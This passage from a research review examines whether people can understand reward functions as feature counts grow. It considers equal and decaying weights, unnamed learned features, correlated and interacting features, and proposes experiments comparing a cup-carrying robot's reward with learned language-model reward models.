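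The gap is small for robots whose engineers name the features in advance. In the studies above, such reward functions have three to eight features, so a designer with six hardly has to extrapolate. The gap is very large for reward functions learned by a neural network.

Some of the small tasks also required less learning than their feature counts suggest. In the demonstration study with three features, the researchers modeled participants as knowing from the start that each action lowers the reward. Because doubling every weight changes no choice, participants had only two ratios of weights left to learn. Merker and colleagues gave all four relevant features the same weight, so participants did not have to learn a ranking.

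Equal weights are actually the hardest case for a reader with limited attention. Suppose someone uses only the three heaviest features and does so perfectly. The angle formula gives these shares of correct choices:

| Feature count | All weights equal | Each weight half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 97% |
| 8 | 71% | 96% |
| 20 | 63% | 96% |

Whether a finding from four features carries over to twenty depends on the weights as well as the number of features. The finding could hold if the weights fall off steeply, because the extra features then hardly matter. With equal weights, a reader who did reasonably well with four features does little better than guessing with twenty. A designer can calculate how much the extra features matter for any linear reward function before showing it to anyone, and could drop some if the lost accuracy is small enough.

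### Unnamed, correlated and interacting features

People who build a feature by hand give it a name that readers understand. A learned feature needs a description, which can be wrong or vague, and studies with hand-named features don't have this source of error. A reader might know that the reward model gives a heavy weight to "privacy and respect" and still not know which of two answers has more of it, whereas in the cup task everyone can see which route passes closer to the person.

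Some reward models for language systems score an answer on a handful of named attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and then combine the scores. Researchers have tested feature counts in this range, so the list itself should be readable. But a neural network produces each score, and the reader has to guess how it scores correctness. By Sanneman and Shah's definitions, the reward complexity is low and the feature complexity is high, and the experiments that varied the number of features can't show how well people understand a reward function of this kind.

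Correlated features make the weights ambiguous. The cup robot has a weight of −2 for speed and −1 for noise. Suppose total speed equalled total noise on every route in its training data. Then any two weights that add up to −3 fit equally well, including +1 for speed and −4 for noise. A teacher who reads "speed: +1" will expect the robot to rush, although on familiar routes it behaves the same as before. If someone then fits a silent motor, the robot will rush. A participant could therefore rank the features perfectly and still misjudge how the robot behaves on familiar routes, or object to a weight that has done no harm so far. The attributes of written answers are probably correlated too, since correct answers tend to be helpful.

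Reading a reward function is most like Halford and colleagues' problems when its features interact. Suppose the robot should avoid the person only when the cup is full. If the designer writes this as a formula, a reader can still work through it in steps, multiplying closeness by fullness before applying the weight. The list of terms may get long, because eight features have 28 possible pairs and twenty have 190. If the interaction is inside a neural network, the reader has no formula and has to work out how the variables relate from examples or graphs. The limit of about four variables shouldn't stop anyone from adding up a list, but it could apply in full here.

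People who learn from examples may not notice that features interact. A viewer who has seen the arm avoid a person three times, each time while carrying a full cup, has little reason to ask for a clip with an empty one. *Reward Function Complexity and Goals in Exploration-Exploitation Tasks* reports that people searching for rewards used several strategies, but did not necessarily choose one that suited the complexity of the function linking features to rewards.

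No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether people can predict a learned reward function with dozens of features, or one for a language model. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas started from unnamed features, but their participants reviewed only summaries of their own tastes. Any claim about whether findings from small reward functions carry over to larger ones is therefore still an extrapolation.

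An experiment could start with one reward function and change one property at a time. One group would see the cup robot's eight features with their names, and another would see the same weights labeled "feature 1" to "feature 8", with a few examples of what each responds to. Any difference between the groups would come from the naming. Other groups would see features that rise and fall together, or a reward function with one interaction between features. Everyone would choose between two routes at a time, and some routes would break the usual correlation, such as a fast route with a silent motor.

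The researchers could then repeat the test with a learned reward model for language, explaining 8, 20 or 50 of its features and asking participants which of two answers the model scores higher. This version needs a group that sees no explanation, because people already expect a reward model to prefer correct and polite answers and could choose correctly 70 percent of the time on that basis alone. If the groups given explanations outperform this group by as much at 50 features as at 8, the case for short explanations would be much weaker for learned rewards. If their advantage disappears at 20 features while people shown 20 named robot features still do well, the likelier obstacle is that the reward model's features are unnamed, correlated or interacting, and a shorter list alone wouldn't remove it.
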